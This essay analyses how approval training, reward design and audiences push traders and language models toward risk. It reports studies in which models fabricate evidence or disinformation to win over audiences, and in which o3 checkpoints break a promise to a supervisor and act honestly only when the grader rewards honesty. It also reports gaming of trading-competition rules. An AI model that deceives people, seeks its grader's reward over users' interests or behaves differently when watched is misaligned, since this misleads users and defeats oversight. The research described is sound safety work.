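Jia and Sun measured this in October 2026 with a system that copied trades automatically. The system made 20 real purchases of about a dollar each and 283 simulated ones.

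| Price compared with the leader's | Real purchases | Simulated purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 13 | 201 |
| About the same | 5 | 61 |
| Lower | 2 | 21 |
| Average difference per contract | +0.6 cents | +1.0 cents |

An extra cent on a 40-cent contract adds 2.5% to its cost, which is a lot for someone who copies trades every day. Copiers who buy at any price would probably do worse, since the system never paid more than 5 cents above the leader's price. About 60% of the system's orders went unfilled in the simulation.

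The system's real purchases cost about $20 and lost $3.04, but the higher prices probably account for only 20 or 30 cents of that loss. The simulated purchases made about $44 overall, but a single bet on the cryptocurrency ether made $56, and the rest lost $12. The experiment is much better evidence about the prices copiers pay than about whether copying is profitable.

It also supports only half of the mechanism. One-dollar orders are far too small to move the price, so the copier's disadvantage must have come from the leader's own purchase, from other traders or from the delay, typically about two minutes. Jia and Sun didn't measure whether a crowd of copiers raises the value of the leader's position. A direct test would compare how prices move after similar trades by leaders with many copiers and leaders with few.

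Even if copiers push up the price, the leader may find it hard to collect the profit. Copiers who buy up the cheap offers raise the price at which others will sell, but the leader needs someone who will buy at the higher price. If nobody will, the gain remains unrealized. It may still improve the leader's position in a ranking that values open positions at the latest price, and a leader who earns fees on copied assets could benefit without selling.

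The effect should be strongest in small markets, where a few thousand dollars can move the price, and close to zero in the market for euros or Apple shares. Where it is strong, it makes a risky trade look safer than it was, because the copiers' purchases support the price while the leader's results are being recorded. The copiers bear more of the risk than the leader. They buy at a higher price, and if their accounts copy the leader's sale automatically, they all try to sell at once, just after the leader has sold.

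## When approval training rewards or punishes risk

A chatbot earns no fees and can't watch its follower count, so the findings about traders don't automatically carry over to it. The argument that an audience also pushes trained models towards risk needs five premises:

1. The agent's score depends on an audience.
2. The audience judges only what it can see.
3. The score is convex in the real outcome, like a performance fee.
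4. The agent can vary how much risk it takes.
5. Training moves the agent towards whatever scores well.

Four of these premises are roughly true for language models. The premise about convexity holds only in some kinds of training, so whether the argument applies depends mostly on that premise.

### The premises that mostly hold

In approval training, an audience gives the scores, but developers now train models in other ways too. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, also lists fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on the model's code. By Lambert's account, reinforcement learning now takes more computing power than the original training on text, so much of the audience is software. The arithmetic is the same whether people or software award the scores,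 because it depends on how outcomes become scores.

Raters and software tests can both miss the consequences of an answer. Raters never find out how the café did, and tests cover only the cases someone thought to write, so a fix that passes them but breaks something else scores as well as a sound one. Users sometimes come back after learning how things turned out, but to use their complaint, a developer would have to connect it to an answer the model gave months earlier.

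Models can also vary their risk. A model that isn't sure of a date can state one flatly, hedge, or admit that it doesn't know. A model fixing a bug can change one line or rewrite the whole file. Because models choose their words partly at random, the same request often produces both cautious and bold answers, and training can favour either.

Training moves models towards behaviour that scores well, but only if they already show that behaviour some of the time. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small simulation, in which a trait can't become more or less common if none of the available actions shows it, however closely the trait is related to reward elsewhere. A model that never gambles won't learn to gamble just because gambling would score well.

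### Why a high average doesn't require a gamble

Training is usually designed to raise the average score, which doesn't depend on how widely the scores are spread. In the café example, suppose the raters who liked the criticism had given it a 10 instead of a 9. Praise and criticism would then both average 7, so training on the average wouldn't favour either, even though the praise gets a 7 almost every time and the criticism gets either a 10 or a 4. A wider spread makes the average harder to estimate, so training gets noisier, but the noise doesn't consistently favour either answer.

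Any taste for risk must therefore come from an earlier step, where the real outcome becomes a score. Let q be the quality of the outcome and f(q) the score it gets. If q has mean m and a small standard deviation s, and f is a smooth curve, then

average score ≈ f(m) + ½ × f″(m) × s²

where f″(m) measures how the curve bends at m. If it bends upwards (a convex reward), f″ is positive and more spread raises the average score. If it bends downwards, more spread lowers the average. On a straight line, f″ is zero and spread makes no difference.

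Suppose developers reward a model for beating a fixed rival answer, and the chance of winning follows the formula for raters' preferences given earlier. The model then gains from risk when it is behind and loses from it when it is ahead, much as traders do when their pay depends on rank. This happens because the curve bends upward when the answer trails and downward when it leads. An answer that trails by 2 points wins 12% of the time. A gamble with equal chances of ending up level or 4 points behind has the same average gap, but it wins 26% of the time, the average of 50% and 2%. For an answer that leads by 2 points, a gamble of the same size lowers the chance of winning from 88% to 74%.

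Standard approval training avoids this particular curve because it raises the reward model's score, not the chance of winning. It can still reward or punish risk in real outcomes. Raters might give a brilliant answer much more credit than a good one, or stop noticing differences once an answer seems good enough, and the reward model would learn to score answers the same way.

### Pass or fail

A reward curve bends most sharply at a threshold. For example, a coding task may award 1 point if the program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the quality of the model's work on a task is normally distributed and the program passes if quality is above 1. The pass rate is then the chance that a standard normal draw exceeds (1 − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

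| Task | Mean quality | Pass rate, standard deviation 1 | Pass rate, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | 16% | 31% |
| Easy | 2 | 84% | 69% |

On the hard task, typical work fails, so the model needs something unusual to pass, and a wider spread nearly doubles its chances. On the easy task, typical work passes, so a wider spread mostly adds ways to fail. Training on pass or fail can therefore teach a model to take risks on hard tasks and avoid them on easy ones.

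That lesson requires the model to tell hard tasks from easy ones. If half the tasks are hard and half are easy, a model that always plays safe and a model that always gambles each pass 50%. Only a model that gambles on the hard tasks and plays safe on the easy ones does better, passing about 57%. If a model can't judge difficulty, the two pressures in this example cancel out.

The reward for gambling on hard tasks and the penalty for gambling on easy ones needn't cancel in practice, because developers choose the tasks. As a model improves, hard tasks become easy, and the reward for gambling on them should turn into a penalty. But the model learns little from a task it always passes, so developers have a good reason to replace that task with a harder one. If they keep doing so, the model will spend much of its training on tasks that reward gambling.

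A pass-or-fail score also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. On the hard task, doubling the standard deviation raises the chance of work with quality below −3 from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 15. Training penalizes such a failure no more than a near miss. For a user, though, the near miss might be a program that doesn't run, while the worse failure might be one that deletes files. Performance fees create the same gap between reward risk and follower risk.

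### Keeping the best of sixteen

Best-of-N selection can reward spread even when the score is linear. The best of 16 answers scores, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

| Style | Average score | Standard deviation | Average best score of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Bold | 0 | 2 | 3.5 |

The careful style is better if the model answers once, and the bold style is better if it answers 16 times and only the best answer counts. With four answers, the two styles do about equally well.

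This can be good for users. If the product itself generates 16 answers and scores them accurately, users of the bold model get better answers and never see the bad ones. Mathematicians who can check a proof by computer should probably want bold attempts. But if the bold model's scores vary more only because of scoring error, the kept answers look excellent even though they are no better than the rest. The copiers who followed the luckiest of 200 traders had the same problem.

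Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model on the winning answers, can pass the bold style on to the model, but only if the answers to the same request include both styles. If they are all in one style, the winner will be in that style too. If each group of 16 has eight careful answers and eight bold ones, a bold answer wins about 61% of the time. A model that learns to imitate the winners would raise its share of bold answers from 50% to about 61%, and further rounds would push the share higher.

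If the developer then releases this model and it answers each request once, users get the bold style's average of 0 instead of the careful style's 1, because the model has learned the style of the winning answers but can't reproduce the luck that made them win. Some of the improvement may still be real, since the model also learns the content of the winning answers and can reuse it for similar questions.

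If developers score each answer separately and train the model to raise its average score, training favors the careful style. Comparing answers two at a time also favors it, because it beats the bold style in 67% of pairs.

Many developers use objectives that compare each answer with a larger group. One of the best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The model writes several answers to the same request, and the training software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. This leaves the careful style ahead, so comparing answers within a group doesn't by itself reward spread the way keeping only the winner does.

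The usual version of GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which matters more for tail risk. Suppose 15 answers score 1 and the other scores 0. After the division, the bad answer gets −3.87 and each good one gets +0.26. These numbers would be the same if the bad answer had scored −1,000. A huge penalty for a disastrous answer could therefore have no more effect than a small one. The division also caps the credit for a single spectacular success at +3.87, which discourages gambling on rare, very high scores.

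### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An exam with no penalty for wrong answers rewards risk. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such exams help explain why language models confidently state falsehoods. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

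Suppose a scoring rule, like a performance fee, rewards success but doesn't penalize failure. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right, even one in 365.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1 stated in the instructions. The expected score from answering is then

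p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If the model is 60% sure of its answer, the choice depends on the penalty:

| Confidence needed, t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but their formula makes it 3.)

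If the penalty is hidden, the model has to guess how cautious to be, and a level of caution that suits a medical question might be too high for a pub quiz. When the instructions state the threshold t, the same model can do well on both.

Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but never lower it. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. Benchmarks test finished models, so their grading doesn't train chatbots directly. It plausibly encourages guessing indirectly, because developers compete for high places on leaderboards and choose training methods that raise their scores, but Kalai and colleagues didn't test how much of the guessing in real models comes from this. They also show that some false statements should arise in the original training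 on text, before anyone grades an answer. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, if 20% appear only once in the training text, a model should get at least about 20% wrong.

A model can also answer and say how sure it is. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the reward over a range of thresholds, which produces a score for the answer and the stated confidence together:

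score = v − (c − v)²

where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of being right. If it says 10%, it expects to score 0.01. If it says 90%, it expects −0.63. The model loses nothing by offering a long shot, as long as it labels the answer as one. For the people who rely on the answer, that label may be worth more than silence.

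### Do models sound surer after training?

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they put the chance at 70%. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart from 2023 that compares GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Before the training, the probabilities the model assigned to the options were close to how often those options were right, but afterward they were much less reliable. The chart can't show whether human approval or another part of the training caused the change.

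*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted strengtheners, which are phrases that express certainty, and weakeners, which express doubt. Models trained on human preferences used more strengtheners than weakeners. Earlier versions, including those trained only to follow instructions, did the opposite.

The reward model in the study gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with strengtheners 0.82 and statements with weakeners −1.86. Human raters similarly disliked doubt, but they chose plain statements slightly more often than strengthened ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that preference training encourages fabrication because raters often prefer confident answers. These results seem to differ a bit from that account, since the raters punished hedging without rewarding extra confidence.

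The practical result may be much the same. When a model makes a plain statement, a reader can't tell whether it had high confidence or left out a hedge because hedging would have lowered its score. "The rent is affordable" sounds equally firm whether the model has a 95% or a 55% chance of being right.

Training could also remove hedges even if the grader ignores tone. Models probably hedge more on questions they are likely to get wrong, so training that keeps correct answers and discards wrong ones would discard hedged answers at a higher rate than confident ones. A researcher could separate this effect from raters' dislike of doubt by comparing how often hedges survive among equally accurate answers.

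Both measurements are also old for this field. GPT-4's successors have gone through far more reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and a score that includes a penalty for errors should lower a model's confidence. Sounding sure is a problem only if the model is wrong more often than its wording suggests, so a newer model that rarely hedges may just know more.

Confident wording is weak evidence of which gambles a model would choose. A chatbot could confidently recommend a cautious choice, for example by telling a user that index funds are definitely the best investment. A direct test would offer a model the same choices before and after approval training, such as one between a sure $50 and an even chance of $110. It would have to separate what the model recommends to users from what it does when its own score is at stake, because the two involve different risks. It should also include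 both hard and easy tasks. If training makes the model take more risk on one kind and less on the other, an average over both could show no change.

### Selected for risk, or responding to the grader?

A selection effect among traders doesn't change how any of them trades. Training blurs the line between selection and changed behaviour, because selecting some of a model's outputs changes the model. It's as if a platform replaced all its traders each month with imitators of the winners. A model can still become bold in two ways. It may acquire bold habits, which it would probably keep whoever is watching. Or it may adjust its boldness to what it has learned about its grader, in which case it could look careful in a test that rewards care and gamble elsewhere.

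Selection alone can do a lot. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as favouring any pattern of thought that leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, starting from whatever patterns were likely beforehand. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, puts a number on this:

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and fitness ÷ average fitness

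If half the answers to the earlier hard task are careful and half are bold, and we train the model on every answer that passes, fitness is the pass rate. Careful answers pass 16% of the time and bold ones 31%, so the equation gives a rise in the share of bold answers from 50% to 66%. The calculation is the same whether or not the model knows that a grader exists.

A trait can spread even if it doesn't increase reward. In the simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, reward depended only on the quality of an action, but some actions also had an extra trait. Under GRPO, the trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and rarer when it was correlated with poor quality. The equation closely matched these changes. If a model's better answers happen to be bolder, boldness could spread in the same way.

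In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested models for reward-seeking. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary behaviour can't reveal this, because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what users want.

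So they changed the beliefs. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one thing and another authority wants the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

rate of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − rate of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A

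Naming both authorities matters because, if the documents had mentioned only the grader, a model might reasonably have inferred that users wanted the same thing. Putting the information in documents instead of in the request also makes the model less likely to treat the task as a test.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right target, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

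They then applied it to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on small coding-style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership.

In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

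| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% shouldn't be attributed to them. The 9% is more striking. The late version became honest when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who preferred to see the task finished, so its good behaviour seems to have depended on who was scoring it.

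This is good evidence that the late version responded to its grader and wasn't merely repeating old habits. It's weaker evidence about audiences and risk, because the grader in the documents was a program that scores code, not a crowd of approving users, and the choices didn't involve gambles. To test risk directly, researchers could use the same method to teach one copy that the grader rewards bold guesses and the other that it rewards caution, then measure how often each guesses on questions it can't answer.

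The effect also varies widely between models. On a choice between two ways of writing a loop, the open model gpt-oss-120b followed the grader by 33 points, and a version that others had trained to cheat on tests followed it by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the corresponding figures were 2 and 15 points. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project posted on LessWrong, reports trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and finding no effect. One project on one model can't overturn the o3 result, but together with Kimi's small effect it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model follow its grader.

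### Why attention to the grader might spread

The variety of the training tasks may explain some of the difference. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 tasks. If they are all of one kind, the model can practice a habit that suits that kind 10,000 times. If they are split evenly among 1,000 kinds, it can practice a habit that suits only one kind just ten times, while working out what the grader rewards can help on all 10,000 tasks.

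*Physics of RL* puts this idea in a toy mathematical model. In the model, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. If both are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary where it takes over is roughly a straight line. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues use a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They predict that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

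Like reward-seeking, careful reasoning and trying to understand what the user wants work almost everywhere. More variety should help all of these strategies, and we can't tell from the argument which will win. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage only on tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the user wanted, because the other strategies lose points there. On this view, a pass-or-fail score that ignores disasters could do harm in two ways, by rewarding gambles and by making it worthwhile to attend to the score.

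A model that responds to its grader might still be careful, depending on what it seeks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that seek reward on the current task from those that seek to be reinforced in training or deployed. A model that cares only about its current score has no reason to avoid a gamble that might ruin its reputation, but one that seeks deployment does, much like a signal provider with loyal followers. The deployment-seeking model would have the most reason to be careful where developers could see it fail.

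## Language models competing for an audience

A company that wants more persuasive adverts can train a language model on the ones people prefer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects a model's honesty. They had two open models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write three kinds of message: sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. They always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

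The model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or article. Twenty simulated people then read both, commented on them and chose one. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all twenty using short biographies, some of them of fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou trained each model in two ways. The first was rejection fine-tuning on the message that most of the audience preferred, which is best-of-N selection with N = 2. The second, which they call text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. They used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. The version that El and Zou presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, has the same headline figures as the original:

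| Task | Gain with the audience | Rise in misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% | Disinformation 22.3%, populist rhetoric 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% | Disinformation 188.6%, promotion of harmful behaviour 16.3% |

The two columns use different units. A gain of 7.5% means the trained model won 57.5% of its contests against the untrained one, while the rises in misbehaviour are percentages of the untrained model's rate.

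Only the social media row takes its figures from a single trained model. In the sales row, the 6.3% gain comes from Llama trained on winning messages, whose deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback, which gained 5.9%. The elections row combines Llama's 4.9% gain with Qwen's misbehaviour figures. That Llama model produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric.

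### How often the models misbehaved

Misbehaviour was mostly rare before and after training. Each cell below gives the share of messages flagged before training, after training on winners, and after training with text feedback.

| Misbehaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing | 0.9% → 1.4%, 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.4%, 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 30.0%, 29.9% | 23.0% → 24.4%, 25.0% |
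| Disinformation, elections | 5.7% → 7.0%, 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4%, 6.4% |
| Disinformation, social media | 1.7% → 4.0%, 4.8% | 7.8% → 6.6%, 5.5% |
| Promotion of harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.7%, 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.2%, 1.4% |

Misbehaviour rose in 18 of these 20 comparisons. Both exceptions were for Llama on social media, where disinformation fell even though the model became more popular. The largest rise, 188.6%, was from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, which is hard to attribute to chance. Qwen's deceptive pitches rose from about 9 to 15, which could easily be chance. El and Zou report how much the results varied across three runs of the detector, but that doesn't show how much retraining the models would change them.

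Misbehaviour rose less consistently with a second simulated audience, whose members El and Zou described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. It rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, although the gains in popularity were mostly larger than with the first audience. Deceptive marketing and populist rhetoric increased in every comparison with both audiences, but disinformation and the promotion of harmful behaviour often fell. Winning over an audience therefore doesn't seem to reduce honesty by a fixed amount.

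To detect misbehaviour, El and Zou gave GPT-4o the source and the message and asked a yes-or-no question. For disinformation, they asked whether the message contained numbers that weren't in the source. One post about a bombing in Pakistan counted as disinformation because it gave 80 deaths where the article had reported at least 78. A false claim without a number wouldn't have counted. For populism, they asked whether the message contained phrases such as "take back", which a politician can use without deceiving anyone.

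The detector agreed with human judgement in 88 of 100 cases, but the check included only ten negative examples for each kind of misbehaviour, too few to reveal a false alarm rate of 1%. The measured rate of deceptive marketing was 1% to 3%, so false alarms could make up a large part of it.

### Risk taking, display or deception?

El and Zou didn't test risk taking. None of the tasks offered a choice between a safe option and a gamble, and inventing a detail may not be a gamble, since it may win votes quite reliably. The populist rhetoric is display. An invented fact is deception if the model can tell that it's false, and otherwise a mistake. In one example, the untrained model made no claim about what a watch case was made of, and the model trained on winners called the materials "high-quality". The model trained with text feedback said the case was silicone, although the product description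 didn't mention silicone.

The simulated shoppers never received the case, so they couldn't return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge. That seems likely for products people can inspect, but less likely for campaign statements, which few voters check.

It's also unclear how much of the misbehaviour the audience caused. Before training, about 1.7% of Qwen's social media posts contained invented numbers. If the same was true of the posts it wrote for training, picking the winner of each pair could raise that share to at most about 3.3%, and only if posts with invented numbers always won. If they won 60% of the time, the share would be just 2%. But after training on the winners, the rate was 4.0%.

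The model may have invented more numbers as it learned a lively, specific style that the audience liked. Or fine-tuning may have made it more careless regardless of what the audience chose. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help separate these explanations, but El and Zou compared the trained models only with the untrained ones and with each other.

### Persuading a sceptical juror

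A later experiment found a much larger effect with a different kind of training. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented evidence was easy to identify. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade a larger language model acting as a juror, which gave a probability of conviction after each turn. The training score was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

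Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model raised a sceptical juror's probability of conviction by 49 percentage points on average. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the average increase was 86 points. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more in two settings they hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

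The trained model used false information in 73% of trials when jurors started at 50% belief, and in nearly all trials when they started at 10%. The reward rises in a straight line with the juror's belief, so the model gains nothing extra from a wider spread of results, even though its behavior looks a bit like that of traders who gamble when they are behind. A simpler explanation is that false claims worked on average. After adjusting for the case and the prompt, Wei and colleagues found that false information and misrepresentation were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final belief. Honest logical appeals were also associated with a higher final belief, so the jurors didn't respond only to dishonesty.

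Wei and colleagues then asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true. Later versions accepted more of these claims as true, especially when asked during a trial. Yet any given version was better at recognizing later versions' fabrications as false than earlier versions' fabrications. Training seems to have made the lies more blatant and the models worse at recognizing them. Wei and colleagues conclude that fabrication comes from both deception and hallucination. However, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model was mistaken, because a model trained to argue for a conviction may keep arguing for it when asked a factual question.

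Models can also make false claims in competitive settings without any such training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports a simulation in which language models ran competing businesses and emailed one another. Nobody prompted them to deceive, but 12.6% of 2,583 emails were misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. Businesses were more likely to send misaligned emails when they were low on stock or had just received one. More capable models were no less likely to send them. All the businesses were competing, so the experiment can't show how often the models would have made false claims without rivals.

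### AI traders with spectators

Alpha Arena, organized by the AI company Nof1, is a competition in which language models trade real money. In the first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each had $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts on Hyperliquid. Anyone could watch, and people could copy the trades through a service called Coinpilot, according to blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions* (2025).

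In Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received new market data and its account details every two to three minutes, then decided what to trade and with how much leverage. Its goal was to make as much profit as possible, although it could also see its Sharpe ratio.

Only two models made money, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four lost between 42% and 59%.

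Results during the season were a poor guide to the final ranking. Claude's account was up 23% on 20 October, mostly because of a single bitcoin position that, when opened, was more than six times the size of the account. The account finished down 42%. DeepSeek was up 46% at one point late in the season, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. Anyone who copied it from then until the end would have lost more than a quarter of their money. Nof1 itself warned that early successes might be luck and that one short run wasn't enough to identify the best model.

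The first season can't show how spectators affect a model. Nof1 used the models without further training, and it describes giving them market data but doesn't mention telling them about spectators or rivals. It found that seemingly trivial changes to the prompt could alter the models' behaviour a lot, so mentioning an audience in the prompt might matter. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) notes that Nof1 also recorded models contradicting their own plans and, in one version of the setup, gaming the rules.

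### When the models knew their rank

Nof1 did tell some models about their rivals in the next season, which began in November 2025. Eight models traded US stocks under four sets of conditions, with $10,000 in each of the 32 accounts. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes the conditions:

- a baseline, with market news and a memory of past trades
- "Monk Mode", which stressed protecting capital and managing risk
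- "Situational Awareness", which showed each model its rank and its rivals' results
- "Max Leverage", which required high leverage on every trade.

In the rank-aware condition of Lu's *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, the goal was to finish first, not to grow the account over the long term. Rewards for rank push human traders who are behind to take more risk, and a model that follows the instruction to finish first might well do the same.

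Lu collected figures from the competition's public accounts, but only for the baseline and the cautious condition, because Lu considered the rank-aware condition irrelevant to how well the models trade. These are the results for seven of the eight models:

| Model | Profit or loss, baseline | Profit or loss, cautious | Average leverage, baseline | Average leverage, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
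| Grok 4.20 | +$48 | +$366 | 9.1 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek | −$5,053 | +$730 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | −$1,252 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 Max | −$4,137 | −$679 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | −$1,915 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Kimi K2 | −$5,765 | −$1,045 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | −$1,094 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

All seven models did better with the cautious prompt. Their average loss fell from about $4,100 to $700, and their average fees fell from about $1,500 to $940, so lower fees account for only about a sixth of the improvement. Only Grok and Qwen changed their leverage much. The models may have put less of their money into each position, which this measure of leverage wouldn't show, or they may have picked better trades.

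This is some evidence that the wording of a prompt can affect an AI trader's losses. But each model had only one account per condition. The seven improvements are also far from independent, because all the models traded the same few stocks over the same month and several may have made similar bets.

Grok 4.20 did best in the rank-aware condition, where it turned $10,000 into $13,459, a gain of about 35%, according to Aigazine. It gained 3.66% in the cautious condition, 1.93% with maximum leverage and 0.48% in the baseline. The first and last of these match Lu's figures.

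Grok may have taken more risk because it was shown its rank, but its result is weak evidence of that. The result was the best of 32 accounts, so it was probably due in part to luck. If showing models their rank makes them take more risk, it should also produce some unusually large losses, and Grok's gain doesn't show how the other seven accounts that were shown their rank did. A return also doesn't show how much leverage a model used or how often it traded. Even with complete figures, this condition couldn't separate the effect of seeing a rank from the effect of being told to finish first.

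### AI portfolios that people copy

Far more money follows AI portfolios on Autopilot, an American copy-trading app. One of them, the Claude Portfolio, started in March 2026 with $50,000. *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain* (Sikder, 2026) reports that the portfolio had attracted about $27 million by early August, when it was up 19% compared with 12% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. By 4 September it was up 31% and had about $49 million.

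The finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira and his team at AI Finance Labs use Claude for research and ideas, but they choose the portfolio's strategy, set its risk limits and control the investment process. If the portfolio took more risk as it grew, the humans rather than the model could be responding to the audience. Six months of returns during a rising market are also weak evidence about tail risk.

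AI Finance Labs runs other portfolios based on ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. By July, nearly 52,000 people had put about $200 million into seven such portfolios, or roughly $3,800 per person. Investors can compare the results and move their money to whichever portfolio has done best, so the selection effect can work on AI portfolios as it does on human traders. Portfolios can also attract investors by means other than performance, and Autopilot advises people who want to launch one to "draw investors in with skill or story".

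Followers can influence what these models do in two ways, although they don't retrain the models. The operator can put follower counts, ranks or recent returns into the prompt, and the model may respond to them. The operator can also keep the models and prompts that attract money and drop the others.

The second way can favour risk even if the models have no information about an audience. Suppose an operator tries five cautious prompts and five bold ones, with monthly returns that vary like those of the cautious and bold traders in the earlier 200-trader example. After one month, a bold prompt will have the best result about 90% of the time. An operator who keeps the winner will therefore usually choose a bold trader, which has a lower expected return than a cautious one.

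According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), researchers mostly evaluate AI traders by their profit on a leaderboard over hours to days. One of the two systems the paper studies had 3,505 accounts, and in each one an AI agent traded newly popular meme coins with a user's real money for 21 days. With so many accounts and so little time, the top of a profit ranking would include many accounts that had gambled and got lucky.

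A platform could also give AI agents points for attracting followers. An agent that saw its score could try to raise it. Even if agents never saw their scores, an operator who compared agents by their points would favour whatever behaviour attracted followers.

### Giving a model a live audience

Social media makes it easier to show a model how its audience reacts. The Decoder's *A new benchmark pits five AI models against each other* describes Social Arena, in which five models have run their own accounts on X since January 2026. Every hour, each model checks its views, likes and other figures before deciding what to post. Arcada Labs, the company behind the benchmark, says it doesn't tell the models to go viral.

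This audience is real and reaches the models through the prompt, but it was very small at first, when the most followed account had 76 followers. The models settled on different subjects, such as sport for Claude and animal behaviour for GPT-5.2, but they might have done so without seeing any figures on how their posts performed. To test the effect of these figures, Arcada Labs would have to run a second set of accounts that never see them, and compare how often the two sets make false or extreme claims.

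*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) studied system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, in 3,600 controlled trials with fictional companies. It links instructions to pursue profit with more permissive behaviour. A profit target differs from an audience because a model can be told to make money without being told that anyone is watching.

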